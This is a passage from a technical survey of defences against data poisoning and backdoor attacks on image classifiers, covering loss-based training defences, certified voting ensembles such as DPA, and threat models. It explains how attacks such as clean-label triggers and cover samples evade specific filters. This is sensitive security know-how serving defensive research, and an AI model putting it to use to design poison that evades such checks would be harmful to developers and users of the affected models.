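where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on sample $i$ of a model with weights $\theta$, $S$ is the set of samples kept, $n$ is the number of samples and $\alpha$ is the share to keep. Finding the best subset exactly is intractable in general, so the method alternates. It selects the $\alpha n$ samples with the smallest current loss, trains on them, recomputes all the losses and selects again. With 50,000 images and $\alpha = 0.95$, each round leaves out 2,500, but not always the same ones. A sample left out in one round can return in the next if the improved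 model fits it better, which a filter that deletes samples once can't allow.

This works if the model learns the clean samples first. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" then has a high loss, as in Meta-Sift, so the method leaves it out. The square therefore never becomes a useful feature, and the network classifies a later triggered sign by its shape. Shen and Sanghavi found that networks were more accurate on clean samples early in training, both when 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong and when the data contained 250 backdoor samples. For linear models, they prove that each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from an error caused by noise, if enough of the data is clean and $\alpha$ is smaller than the clean share. The proof assumes that the attacker corrupts only labels, so it doesn't cover triggers.

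High loss does not reliably identify clean-label poison. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) took 500 images poisoned by gradient matching and searched for the smallest subset that made the attack succeed. About 8% of the poisoned images were enough when the network was trained from scratch. Dropping the samples with the highest loss removed mostly clean images and missed many of the poisoned images that made the attack work.

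Their own method, EPIC, removes training samples with isolated gradients. An effective poisoned image carries the label of one class but pushes the weights in a direction that suits another. Each such image does this differently, so few others in its class have a similar gradient. Every few rounds, EPIC chooses a set of representative samples in each class, assigns every other sample to the nearest representative and deletes any representative with no samples assigned to it. This reduced the success of gradient matching from 45% to 1% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.0% to 90.3%. EPIC never brings a deleted sample back, so it is a filter that runs during training, although the paper's subtitle calls it "robust training".

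### Learning the backdoor in order to unlearn it

Like trimmed-loss training, Anti-Backdoor Learning uses training loss to identify suspect samples, but it looks for the lowest losses instead of the highest. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained networks on nine kinds of poisoned data and found that the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones, in most cases almost to zero within two passes through the data. This happens because a trigger such as a yellow square is easier to learn than all the ways a traffic sign can look.

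Clean samples reach a low loss too, if somewhat later, so the method first widens the gap. For the first 20 of 100 passes it uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on a sample and $\gamma$ is 0.5. When a sample's loss drops below 0.5, the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up. Clean samples hover around the threshold, while poisoned samples tend to fall through it. The method then isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss and spends the remaining passes minimising

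$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell]$$

The minus sign makes the network worse at fitting the isolated samples, a step called gradient ascent or unlearning. If 5,000 of 50,000 images carry the yellow square, the isolated set holds at most 500 of them, and at least 4,500 stay in the data the network keeps learning from. Because all 5,000 images pair the same square with the same label, unlearning the isolated ones can break that link for the rest.

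Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Success rates against the defended networks ranged from 0% to 30%. Clean accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for the undefended networks. With half the training set poisoned, the method still cut the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 5%.

Li and colleagues also tried other uses for the isolated samples in the BadNets attack. Shuffling their labels left an attack success rate of 30.2%, discarding them and retraining from scratch left 11.2%, and unlearning them left 3.0%. Clean accuracy was almost identical in the last two cases. These results suggest that unlearning suspected samples works better than discarding them, but the comparison may not be even. The alternatives had 20% of the data isolated, while the unlearning figure is identical to the one from the main experiment, which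 isolated 1%. Still, a filter that catches only part of the poison has a disadvantage, because the samples it misses can teach the model the backdoor and nothing in the retraining counteracts it.

Unlearning raises the loss on a stop sign labelled "speed limit", which makes that label less likely, but the network has to learn the correct label, "stop", from the clean samples. For four of the ten attacks, the success rate after unlearning was below 0.1%. A network with 89% accuracy would mistakenly put about 1.2% of images from other classes into any given class if its errors were evenly spread. The much lower rates suggest that the network may have learned to avoid the attacker's label whenever it detects the trigger. In that case it could misread a real speed-limit sign with a Post-it on it, and a low attack success rate wouldn't reveal the error. The risk is greatest with clean-label poison,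 where the isolated samples belong to the class that the network learns to avoid.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair a model after training, using a small set of clean data. The method estimates how the trigger shifts the model's internal representation, applies that shift to clean samples and trains the model to give them their original labels.

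### Keeping the picture and distrusting the label

Decoupling-based training starts from the observation that false labels do harm by shaping the features the network learns. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore train the network in three stages, learning the features without labels first and introducing the labels later.

The first stage uses SimCLR, a method that makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to represent the two copies similarly and different images differently. A doctored stop sign looks mostly like a stop sign, so its representation falls among those of other stop signs and not in the separate cluster that activation clustering looks for. In the second stage, the developer freezes these features and trains only the final layers, using all the labels. A stop sign labelled "speed limit"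 then looks like a labelling mistake and has a high loss. The method keeps the labels for the half of the data with the lowest loss and deletes them for the other half.

The third stage trains the whole network on both halves by semi-supervised learning, in which the network predicts labels for unlabelled images and then trains on those predictions. Since the doctored sign is grouped with stop signs, its predicted label will usually be "stop". A poisoned sample can thus train the network to classify an octagon with a yellow square on it as a stop sign, which is correct.

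With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, Huang and colleagues' defence reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1.0% and clean accuracy from 94.9% to 92.4%. The success rate was below 2% in every other main test, including one with a label-consistent attack. When they learned the features with labels and left everything else the same, the attack succeeded every time. When they kept the label-free features but trained only the final layers, and only on trusted samples, the success rate was 4.0% and clean accuracy fell to 78.9%. The full defence's higher clean accuracy comes partly from keeping the doubtful images and partly from retraining the whole network.

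Trusting only half the labels makes detection easy. Of the 25,000 images that lose their labels, at most 2,500 are poisoned in this attack, so at least 22,500 are clean. A filter that discarded that many clean images would be hard to use, but here the model still trains on them without their labels.

### Strong backdoors, weak backdoors and the low-loss rule

Trimmed-loss training treats a low loss as a sign of clean data, while Anti-Backdoor Learning treats it as a sign of poison. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* explains how both assumptions can hold. The network learns a strong backdoor, with a conspicuous trigger and many poisoned samples, before the clean task, but learns a weak one after it.

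An attacker can weaken a backdoor by adding cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels. Some stop signs with a yellow square are then labelled "speed limit" and others "stop", so the square alone no longer predicts the label, and the network takes longer to learn when the square changes it. One such attack, AdapBlend, still succeeded 82% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning.

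Anti-Backdoor Learning's detection step, set here to isolate the 5% of samples with the lowest loss, caught 95% of the poison in a simple patch attack on CIFAR-10 when 5% of the data was poisoned. With 0.3% poisoned, it caught 2%, and against AdapBlend it caught none. Yet at 0.3% the patch attack still succeeded 99% of the time, so a backdoor that the network learns late can work almost perfectly once training is over. Li and colleagues had argued that a more effective attack is also learned faster and so is easier to isolate, but these results show that attackers can avoid this trade-off.

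Decoupling-based training caught at least 97% of the poisoned samples in both attacks that used false labels. But at 5% poisoning, it caught only 30% in Freq, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint high-frequency pattern. Deleting labels doesn't help when the trigger appears only on pictures of the target class, because the model can learn the pattern as part of what that class looks like even without labels.

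Prototype-Guided Robust Learning combines a check for weak backdoors with one for strong ones. It needs ten clean images per class, whose average representation serves as the class's prototype. For weak backdoors, it gives each training sample the label of a nearby prototype and trains on the sample only if this matches the label in the dataset. The assignment also spreads samples roughly evenly over the classes. Without that constraint, nearly everything collapsed into one class early on, and the finished network had an accuracy of 16%. For strong backdoors, it measures how far each sample lies from the clean images of its class and turns the distance into a weight $w_i$ between $-1$ and 1 in the loss

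$$L = \sum_{i \in I_t} w_i \cdot \text{CE}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $I_t$ is the set of samples that passed the label check and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. A sample far from the clean images gets a negative weight, so the network unlearns it, and the weight becomes zero once the network no longer gives the sample its dataset label.

With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the label check alone caught 98% of AdapBlend's poison but only 1% of the patch attack's. The distance check caught 98% of the patch attack's poison and 99% of AdapBlend's at that rate, but only 7% of AdapBlend's when 0.3% of the data was poisoned. Together, the two checks caught 86% to 100% of the poison in all six CIFAR-10 tests and flagged 2% to 3% of clean samples. In the main comparison, attack success stayed below 2% and clean accuracy above 90%, while each of the eight rival methods failed badly against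 at least one attack. With other network designs, attack success reached 6%. The defence also needs a trusted set of clean images, and accuracy dropped from 92% to 87% when that set had one image per class instead of ten.

These figures also qualify the claim in the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that most training-time defences remain "largely ineffective" against clean-label or stealthy backdoors. Decoupling-based training stopped the label-consistent attack but missed much of Freq. Anti-Backdoor Learning caught 93% of Freq's poison at the higher poisoning rate and 1% at the lower. The success of these defences seems to depend more on how fast the network learns the trigger, and whether it can do so without labels, than on whether the labels look right.

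Newer defences still rely on the network learning the backdoor early. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a "honeypot" branch that gives the network an easy path for whatever it learns first. The backdoor collects in this branch, which the defence then removes. This needs no clean data, but an attack with cover samples would be a hard test, because the network doesn't learn that kind of backdoor first.

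### Robust training with a detector inside

The forecasting study *TimeGuard* (2026) describes defences that act during training as typically "reducing the influence of potentially poisoned samples". To do that, a developer must first decide which samples those are. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning* reports true-positive and false-positive rates for seven of the eight rival methods it classes as robust learning. The exception, CBD, trains one network that mainly captures the backdoor and a second that shares as little information with the first as possible, so it never flags individual samples as suspect.

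Some methods that train on poisoned data still end by discarding samples. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) call their method, HARVEY, a training-time defence. It first trains a network to be as backdoored as possible, by repeatedly learning the samples with the lowest loss and unlearning those that appear clean. The resulting network fits poisoned samples well and most clean ones badly, so the two are easy to separate. HARVEY then uses an earlier, less extreme version of the network to recover clean samples of the target class that the final version had flagged. Like spectral signatures, it discards the remaining suspects and trains a new model on the rest. Zhao and Wressnegger report attack success below 2% in the worst case, in tests that mostly used 10% poisoning.

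The finished model was also tested on the discarded poisoned images, which it had never trained on. In an attack that blends a faint trigger image into each picture, it assigned them to their original classes, even though the dataset still carried the attacker's labels. Discarding the poisoned images had therefore led the model to classify triggered images correctly, which is the aim of robust training.

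A defence called "robust training" therefore may or may not differ in kind from a filter. Anti-Backdoor Learning, decoupling-based training and HARVEY all rank samples by their loss. Anti-Backdoor Learning then unlearns the suspected samples, decoupling-based training strips their labels and HARVEY deletes them. Augmentation, DP-SGD and adversarial training against poisons need no such ranking, and neither do voting ensembles, which divide the training data among many models.

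## Can protection be guaranteed without finding the poison?

A low attack success rate shows that a defence stopped the attacks researchers tried, but somebody may later design a better attack. A certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated budget can succeed. Voting ensembles can provide certificates without looking for poisoned samples, because they limit how many votes any one sample can change.

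### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the best-known method of this kind, usually shortened to DPA. It has three steps:

1. Assign every training sample to one of $k$ parts by means of a hash, a number computed from that sample alone. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
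3. Show a new input to all $k$ models and return the label with the most votes. In a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The hash matters because it assigns each sample to a part regardless of the other samples. If the developer instead assigned samples to parts in turn, one inserted sample would move every later one to a different part, and the attacker could disturb almost all the models. With a hash, inserting or removing a sample changes only one part. Training also has to be repeatable, since otherwise a model's vote could change even if its data stayed the same. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples in each part and fix the random seed.

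The certificate follows from this. One inserted or removed sample affects one model, and the worst that this model can do is switch its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If label $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, it therefore survives any attack of up to

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

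insertions or removals. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival label $c'$ would win a tie and 0 if it would lose, and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph of a stop sign. "Stop" gets 150 votes, "speed limit" gets 60, and the other 40 go to other signs. "Stop" leads by 90 votes, so after 45 changes the count could be 105 to 105, and "stop" still wins if it wins ties. If ties go to "speed limit", the label survives only 44 changes, after which "stop" leads by at least 106 to 104. Putting many poisoned samples into one part doesn't help the attacker, because each part has only one vote.

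Altering an existing image counts as two changes because it removes the original and inserts a new version, which the hash may send to a different part. A budget of 45 therefore covers 45 added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square, but only 22 altered existing pictures.

More parts allow larger certificates, since with $k$ parts no label can be certified against more than $k/2$ changes, but they also leave each model with less data. With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trained on about 1,000 images. Single models labelled 56% of test images correctly, and the ensemble labelled 70%. With 250 parts, those figures fell to 35% and 56%. Levine and Feizi could certify correct labels for half the test images against nine insertions or removals with 50 parts, but only five with 250. On MNIST, a much easier set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they could certify half the test images against 509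 insertions or removals with 3,000 parts.

Nine images is far fewer than real attacks use. One of the SPECTRE tests, for example, used 125. The ensemble might well withstand an attack of that size, because few poisoned samples will flip a vote in the most harmful way, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### The same label, not necessarily the right one

DPA's certificate guarantees that an ensemble trained with the attacker's changes gives an input the same label as one trained without them, but that label may be wrong. If the clean ensemble reads a muddy stop sign as "yield" and the label is certified, the poisoned ensemble will make the same mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose predicted label is both correct and certified. Computing this requires the true labels of the test inputs.

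The comparison works in both directions, so a developer can count the votes of models trained on suspect data. If "stop" wins by 150 to 60 and the attacker made at most 44 changes, an ensemble trained on the clean data would also have predicted "stop". But the developer can't tell from the votes how many changes the attacker made, and so has to assume a limit.

For a triggered input, the certificate is about the label the clean ensemble would give the stop sign with the Post-it still on it. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting therefore protects against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data. This assumption is reasonable for a small Post-it, which wouldn't change a clean model's prediction, but less so for a sticker that covers half the word "stop" or a pattern designed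 to fool unpoisoned networks.

A stronger guarantee compares the triggered input with the same input before the attacker added the trigger. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains one by adding random noise to each input before DPA's models vote. The noise blurs the difference between the two versions of the input. If there are $N$ parts and the attacker makes $R$ changes, a model picked at random is affected with a probability of at most $R/N$. Otherwise only the trigger can matter, and the noise limits its effect to some number $\delta_b$, which grows with the size of the trigger. The total effect is at most

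$$\frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b$$

and the label is safe if the winner's lead, as a share of the votes, is more than twice this. Without a trigger, $\delta_b$ is zero and the rule reduces to DPA's own. In the example, the lead is 90/250, or 0.36. If it stayed the same on noisy inputs, an attacker who made 20 changes would also need a trigger with an effect of about 0.11 to endanger the label.

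These joint guarantees cover only very small triggers. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a random sample of the data and add noise to both training and test images. When telling handwritten 1s from 7s, they certified over 45% of test images against an attacker who alters 2% of the training images but not their labels. An earlier method that added noise without sampling gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% were altered. But Rose and Oprea's result limits the attacker's changes to each image, and the trigger, to a distance of 1, which on the usual scale is like turning one black pixel white. A yellow square would easily exceed that limit. They also had to train 10,000 models, and their certificates are statistical, holding with 99.9% confidence.

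### Certifying a label as correct, or abstaining

A learner can certify that a label is true if it may abstain on difficult inputs. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) shows how. Suppose that the correct labelling rule belongs to a known family of rules and fits the clean data perfectly, and that the attacker has corrupted at most $b$ samples. The correct rule then disagrees with at most $b$ samples in the dataset. The learner considers every rule in the family that meets this condition. If they all give an input the same label, that label must be true, because the correct rule is among them. Otherwise, the learner abstains.

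This guarantee also holds for triggered inputs, provided that the correct rule labels them correctly. The difficulty is choosing the family of rules. Balcan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for linear rules and well-behaved data. But a large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, so a family containing all such networks would nearly always include two that label a given input differently, and the learner would almost never certify anything.

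### Larger certificates from the same data

Later voting methods change how the models share the data or how the developer counts the votes. Bagging trains each model on an independent random sample, so its certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced finite aggregation, which cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. A poisoned sample reaches the same share of the models as in DPA, but the hash decides which models receive it together. Some of those models will already be voting for the attacker's label, so the attacker gains nothing by poisoning them.

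*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses votes that DPA leaves unused. In the stop-sign example, 40 models voted for neither of the two leading labels. In a second round, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If 30 of the 40 vote for "stop", it wins 180 to 70, and reversing that result takes more than 55 changes instead of more than 45. The run-off also gives the attacker new options, such as eliminating "stop" in the first round or promoting a different opponent to the second. The certificate has to be based on whichever attack needs the fewest changes, so a run-off doesn't enlarge it for every input.

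The table compares finite aggregation with a boosted version of DPA that uses a run-off and averages 16 models for each part. The budget is the number of insertions or removals.

| Dataset | Budget | Share of training set | Finite aggregation | Boosted DPA with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0.17% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| MNIST | 500 | 0.83% | 32.0% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.02% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
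| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| GTSRB | 10 | 0.03% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| GTSRB | 20 | 0.05% | 47.5% | 58.0% |

Rezaei and colleagues also list a result of 47.6% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 20, using 32 models per part. On GTSRB, the same step from 16 models to 32 added less than half a percentage point, so this jump is hard to explain and the lower figure is safer. These still appear to be about the best certificates against an attacker who can insert and remove anything. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, April 2026) still called this family of methods the state of the art.

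Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues flip training labels at random and take the consensus over all possible flips. For linear classifiers, they can calculate this consensus directly, without training an ensemble. The method certifies correct labels against 175 flips for half of the test images in CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi reach 392 with a variant of DPA. Because the attacker can't change the images, all the models can share features learned from the whole dataset without labels, and each part supplies only labels. Even with 1,000 parts, the ensemble labelled 89% of clean images correctly, compared with 45% for ordinary DPA.

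DPA assumes that a single bad sample can switch a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many label flips it would take to switch each model's vote, then find the fewest flips that would change the outcome. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the winner. The attacker has to switch four votes, so DPA certifies three flips. If each vote took 40 flips to switch, the true limit would be 159. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts and using this method certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median image than splitting it into 1,000 parts under DPA's assumption. The exact calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width, though, and real networks need looser bounds.

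Certificates also exist for a single, ordinary training run. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes one that bounds how far an attacker can push the network's weights at each step. In a test on medical scans, the guaranteed accuracy fell below that of the model before fine-tuning when the attacker could change about 500 images in each batch of 6,000 by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel. An attacker might not be able to do that much damage in practice, because the bound assumes the worst case at every step.

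### The lethal dose conjecture

There may be a limit to how much poison any defence can tolerate. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that this limit depends on how much clean data the task requires. If the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean samples to label an input correctly, a defence trained on $N$ samples can tolerate at most about $N/n$ poisoned ones. With 50,000 samples and a task that requires 1,000, the limit would be around 50, up to a constant factor that the conjecture does not specify.

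The reasoning starts from two possible worlds, $U$ and $V$, in which the same input has different correct labels. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two worlds. Telling the worlds apart takes at least on the order of $1/\delta$ samples, so $n$ is about $1/\delta$ or more. An attacker who knows both worlds can take $N$ samples from $U$ and change an average of $\delta N$ of them so that the result has exactly the same distribution as data from $V$. When $n$ is about $1/\delta$, this is about $N/n$ changes.

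No filter could find the poison after such an attack, because the dataset would look exactly like clean data from the other world. The conjecture therefore applies to detect-and-discard defences as well as to voting. Filters have worked against hundreds of poisoned images in experiments, but those attacks left traces in the data or the model, whereas the conjecture is about the worst possible attack.

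Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified tasks. In one, the images already fall into $k$ perfect clusters, and the learner only has to match clusters to labels. Learning this takes on the order of $k$ clean samples, and an attacker can defeat any learner by poisoning a share of the data on the order of $1/k$. The other two tasks involve pure memorisation and classes with bell-shaped distributions. Nobody has proved the conjecture for photographs or other realistic data.

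If the conjecture is true, DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A developer who gives each model $n$ of the $N$ samples gets $N/n$ parts, and the certificates grow in proportion to the number of parts, so further improvement would have to come mainly from models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's models with stronger data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the models matched the old ones' accuracy with half the data, which allowed twice as many parts and roughly doubled the poisoning budget that the ensemble tolerated at similar certified accuracy. On GTSRB, the budget more than tripled.

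### Guarantees for filters

Filters can have certificates too, but these cover different things. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published one of the first in 2017, in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their defender deletes every sample outside some region $F$, for instance those too far from the centre of their class, and trains a model on the rest. The certificate accepts that some poison will get through and limits the damage it can do. Losses are never negative, so the model's loss on the $n$ clean samples $D_c$ can't be greater than its loss on the clean and poisoned samples together. If $\hat\theta$ is the trained model and $D_p$ the poison, then

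$$\frac{1}{n} L(\hat\theta; D_c) \;\le\; \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)$$

where $L$ is the summed loss and the attacker may add only a fixed number of samples. For linear models, Steinhardt and colleagues could calculate the right-hand side, along with an attack that often came close to it. Two image datasets proved resistant, but on a set of film reviews, adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

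The bound assumes that the filter doesn't delete clean samples with a large influence on the model and that test data resemble the clean training data. As Levine and Feizi point out, it concerns average accuracy, not any particular input. That makes it useful against availability attacks but not against backdoors, which barely affect the average loss on clean data.

*RPP* offers a certificate for the detection of individual poisoned samples. The developer first trains a model on the suspect data, then adds random noise $\epsilon$ to each training image $x$ and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities $p$ change:

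$$\Delta P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\, \lVert p(x) - p(x+\epsilon) \rVert_\infty$$

The score is the average, over many draws of noise, of the largest change in any class's probability. A strong trigger keeps the prediction on the attacker's label despite the noise, so a low score is suspicious. The threshold comes from a small set of images known to be clean. With 100 such images and a chosen error rate of 5%, the theoretical upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 6%. The bound holds only if the clean images come from the same distribution as the data under inspection.

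The measured false-positive rates were often much higher. In the certification tests, they ranged from 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and reached 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet, depending on how unevenly the images were spread over the classes. One possible reason is that the model has trained on the images being inspected but not on the 100 reference images. Its predictions may be steadier on images it has seen, which would make clean training images look suspicious.

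The other half of the certificate guarantees that the detector will catch any poisoned sample whose trigger is larger than a certain size. This guarantee assumes that the model has already learned the backdoor and that noise lowers the model's confidence in the attacker's label. The minimum size depends on an upper limit for the poisoned sample's own score, which the developer can't observe and has to estimate from the clean images. On four datasets, the detector caught 84.5% to 100% of poisoned samples with triggers above a chosen size. Against a wider range of attacks on CIFAR-10, where the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, it caught as few as 52%.

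This guarantee covers only detection, so the retrained model may still contain a backdoor. It applies to large triggers, whereas Rose and Oprea's guarantee applies to small ones.

DPA's certificate no longer holds if a filter runs on the whole dataset before it is split into parts, because one poisoned sample can change which clean samples the filter deletes, and those may belong to many different parts. The certificate does hold if a separate, deterministic filter runs inside each part, since the proof allows any deterministic training procedure there. But with 50 parts on CIFAR-10, each filter would have only about 100 images per class.

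## What does each defence assume about the attacker?

DPA's certificate depends on one stated assumption, that the attacker changes no more than a certain number of samples. Filters and most robust training methods make several assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change, and their papers don't always state them. The defender may also need to know something about the attack, such as the amount of poison, which is easy to supply in an experiment but hard to find out in practice.

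### What each side knows and can do

Cinà and colleagues list three things an attacker might know: the clean training data, the model, and the inputs the model will receive after training. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, which is the worst case for the defender. A black-box attacker usually collects similar data, trains a substitute model and prepares poison that works on the substitute, hoping it will also work on the real model. For some attacks, the attacker must also know the later inputs, such as the picture used in the targeted attack on the aeroplane. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the poison to get past it.

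The attacker may also be limited in how many samples they can change, whether they can change the labels, or how much each picture may differ from the original. Abad and colleagues give the example of someone who puts stickers on real stop signs and hopes that photographs of them end up in a training set. This person may know nothing about the model and has no control over the labels or over how many of the photographs the developer uses. The company in *BadNets* is at the other extreme, because it trains the whole model for a customer. No filter can help that customer, who never sees the data the company really used.

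Cinà and colleagues also list four things a defender may have: the poisoned training data, a separate clean dataset, control over training, and access to the finished model's weights. A filter needs the training data and the ability to retrain. A method that repairs a finished model needs its weights and usually some clean data. Abad and colleagues found that defences applied before training often also require auxiliary models or examples of poisoned data, and a defender can't have examples of every possible attack.

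Assuming that the developer has clean data is also a strong assumption. Geiping and colleagues point out that a developer whose data collection has been compromised may be unable to tell which samples are clean, so their own defence uses no trusted data.

### The attacker moves first

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes poisoning as a zero-sum game. The attacker sees the clean training data and the test data, knows how the defender will filter and train, and adds a fixed number of poisoned samples. The defender then deletes whatever looks anomalous in the combined data and trains on the rest. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a longer game in which the defender can also repair the trained model with trusted data and change how the model handles new inputs.

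Moving first is a disadvantage for the attacker, who can't revise the poison once the developer has collected it. But if the defender uses a published method, the attacker can simulate the defender's whole response beforehand and choose poison that survives it. The defender benefits from moving second only by doing something the attacker couldn't foresee. Geiping and colleagues, for example, assume the attacker knows the network's design, the training procedure and the defence, but not the network's random starting weights or the order of the training samples. A defender may also have trusted images that the attacker has never seen, or use a filter invented after the attack.

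The defender must also have a reason to re-examine the training. Geiping and colleagues note that after an availability attack, the developer can adjust the training until accuracy recovers. With a backdoor, the developer doesn't get this feedback from accuracy.

### A trigger or a feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. Many filters borrow from robust statistics, which studies how to learn from data when an adversary has chosen a small share of it. Its guarantees depend on knowing something about the clean data, for example that its distribution is roughly bell-shaped, and no comparable description exists for photographs.

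Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate the problem with ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the modified dataset tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when a hat was added. The hat worked as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, and a dataset that nobody had tampered with might contain some.

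In another case, they didn't change the training data. Models trained on ImageNet learn to recognise tennis balls so readily that pasting a small one into a picture of something else can make them label the picture "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work that found the same effect in CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to a picture makes a model more likely to label it "deer". Someone who knows this can manipulate the model just as if it had a backdoor, but there are no poisoned samples for a filter to remove.

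A defender who sees only the dataset cannot tell whether it has been poisoned without assuming something about what clean data or attacks look like. Suppose an attacker produces a dataset containing 500 pictures of cats in hats, and an honest photographer happens to produce exactly the same one. An algorithm that sees only the dataset must flag the same pictures in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. This argument does not rule out using evidence from outside the dataset, such as a record of who uploaded each picture.

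### Four assumptions and how they fail

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume. Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples occupy different regions of the network's internal representation. An attacker who knows this can try to make those regions overlap.

Other defences make assumptions about the trigger itself, for example that it is small. The hats defeat these defences because a hat can cover a good part of the picture without looking out of place.

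A defence can also examine how the poison affects the model. Training on stop signs labelled "speed limit" doesn't help a model read ordinary signs, so a filter by Jin and others assumes that poisoned samples fail to improve accuracy on the rest of the data, and looks for samples like that. This works whatever the trigger looks like. But a clean-label attack can violate this assumption, since a correctly labelled image of a bird with a trigger on it may still help a model recognise birds.

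Certified voting makes an assumption about the clean data. DPA can be both accurate and hard to attack only if the features that appear in more samples than the attacker can change are enough for good accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because many features that matter for accuracy are rare. If only 40 photographs in a training set show a stop sign half covered in snow, and DPA divides the set into 250 parts, at least 210 of its models will be trained without any of those photographs. Those models may well misclassify such a sign, even if a single model trained on all the data would classify it correctly.

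The certificate remains valid despite this objection. When rare features matter, the ensemble becomes less accurate or wins by fewer votes, and the developer can measure both. The filter, however, gives no warning when latent separability fails, and the dataset it returns still contains the poison.

The table applies the same questions to some of the defences described so far.

| Defence | Assumption about the attack | What the defender must know | What can defeat it |
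|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Poison stands out in the network's representation | Roughly how many samples are poisoned | Poison that overlaps with clean samples |
| Nearest-neighbour filter | Clean samples outnumber poison near the target | An upper limit on the amount of poison | More poison than clean samples of the target's class |
| Trimmed-loss training | The network fits poison late | Roughly what share of the data is clean | Poison with a low loss |
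| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The network fits poison early | Nothing specific | A trigger that the network learns late |
| Adversarial training against poisons | The attacker's changes resemble the simulated ones | The kind and size of change | A different kind of change |
| DPA | The attacker changes a limited number of samples | An upper limit on that number | More changes than the limit |

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

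Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that is tied to the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything that is either present in a picture or absent from it, such as cat ears or a yellow square. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average score that models give to the dataset's label for a picture with the feature, when $k$ other pictures in their training data have it too. The feature's strength is what one more such picture adds:

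$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

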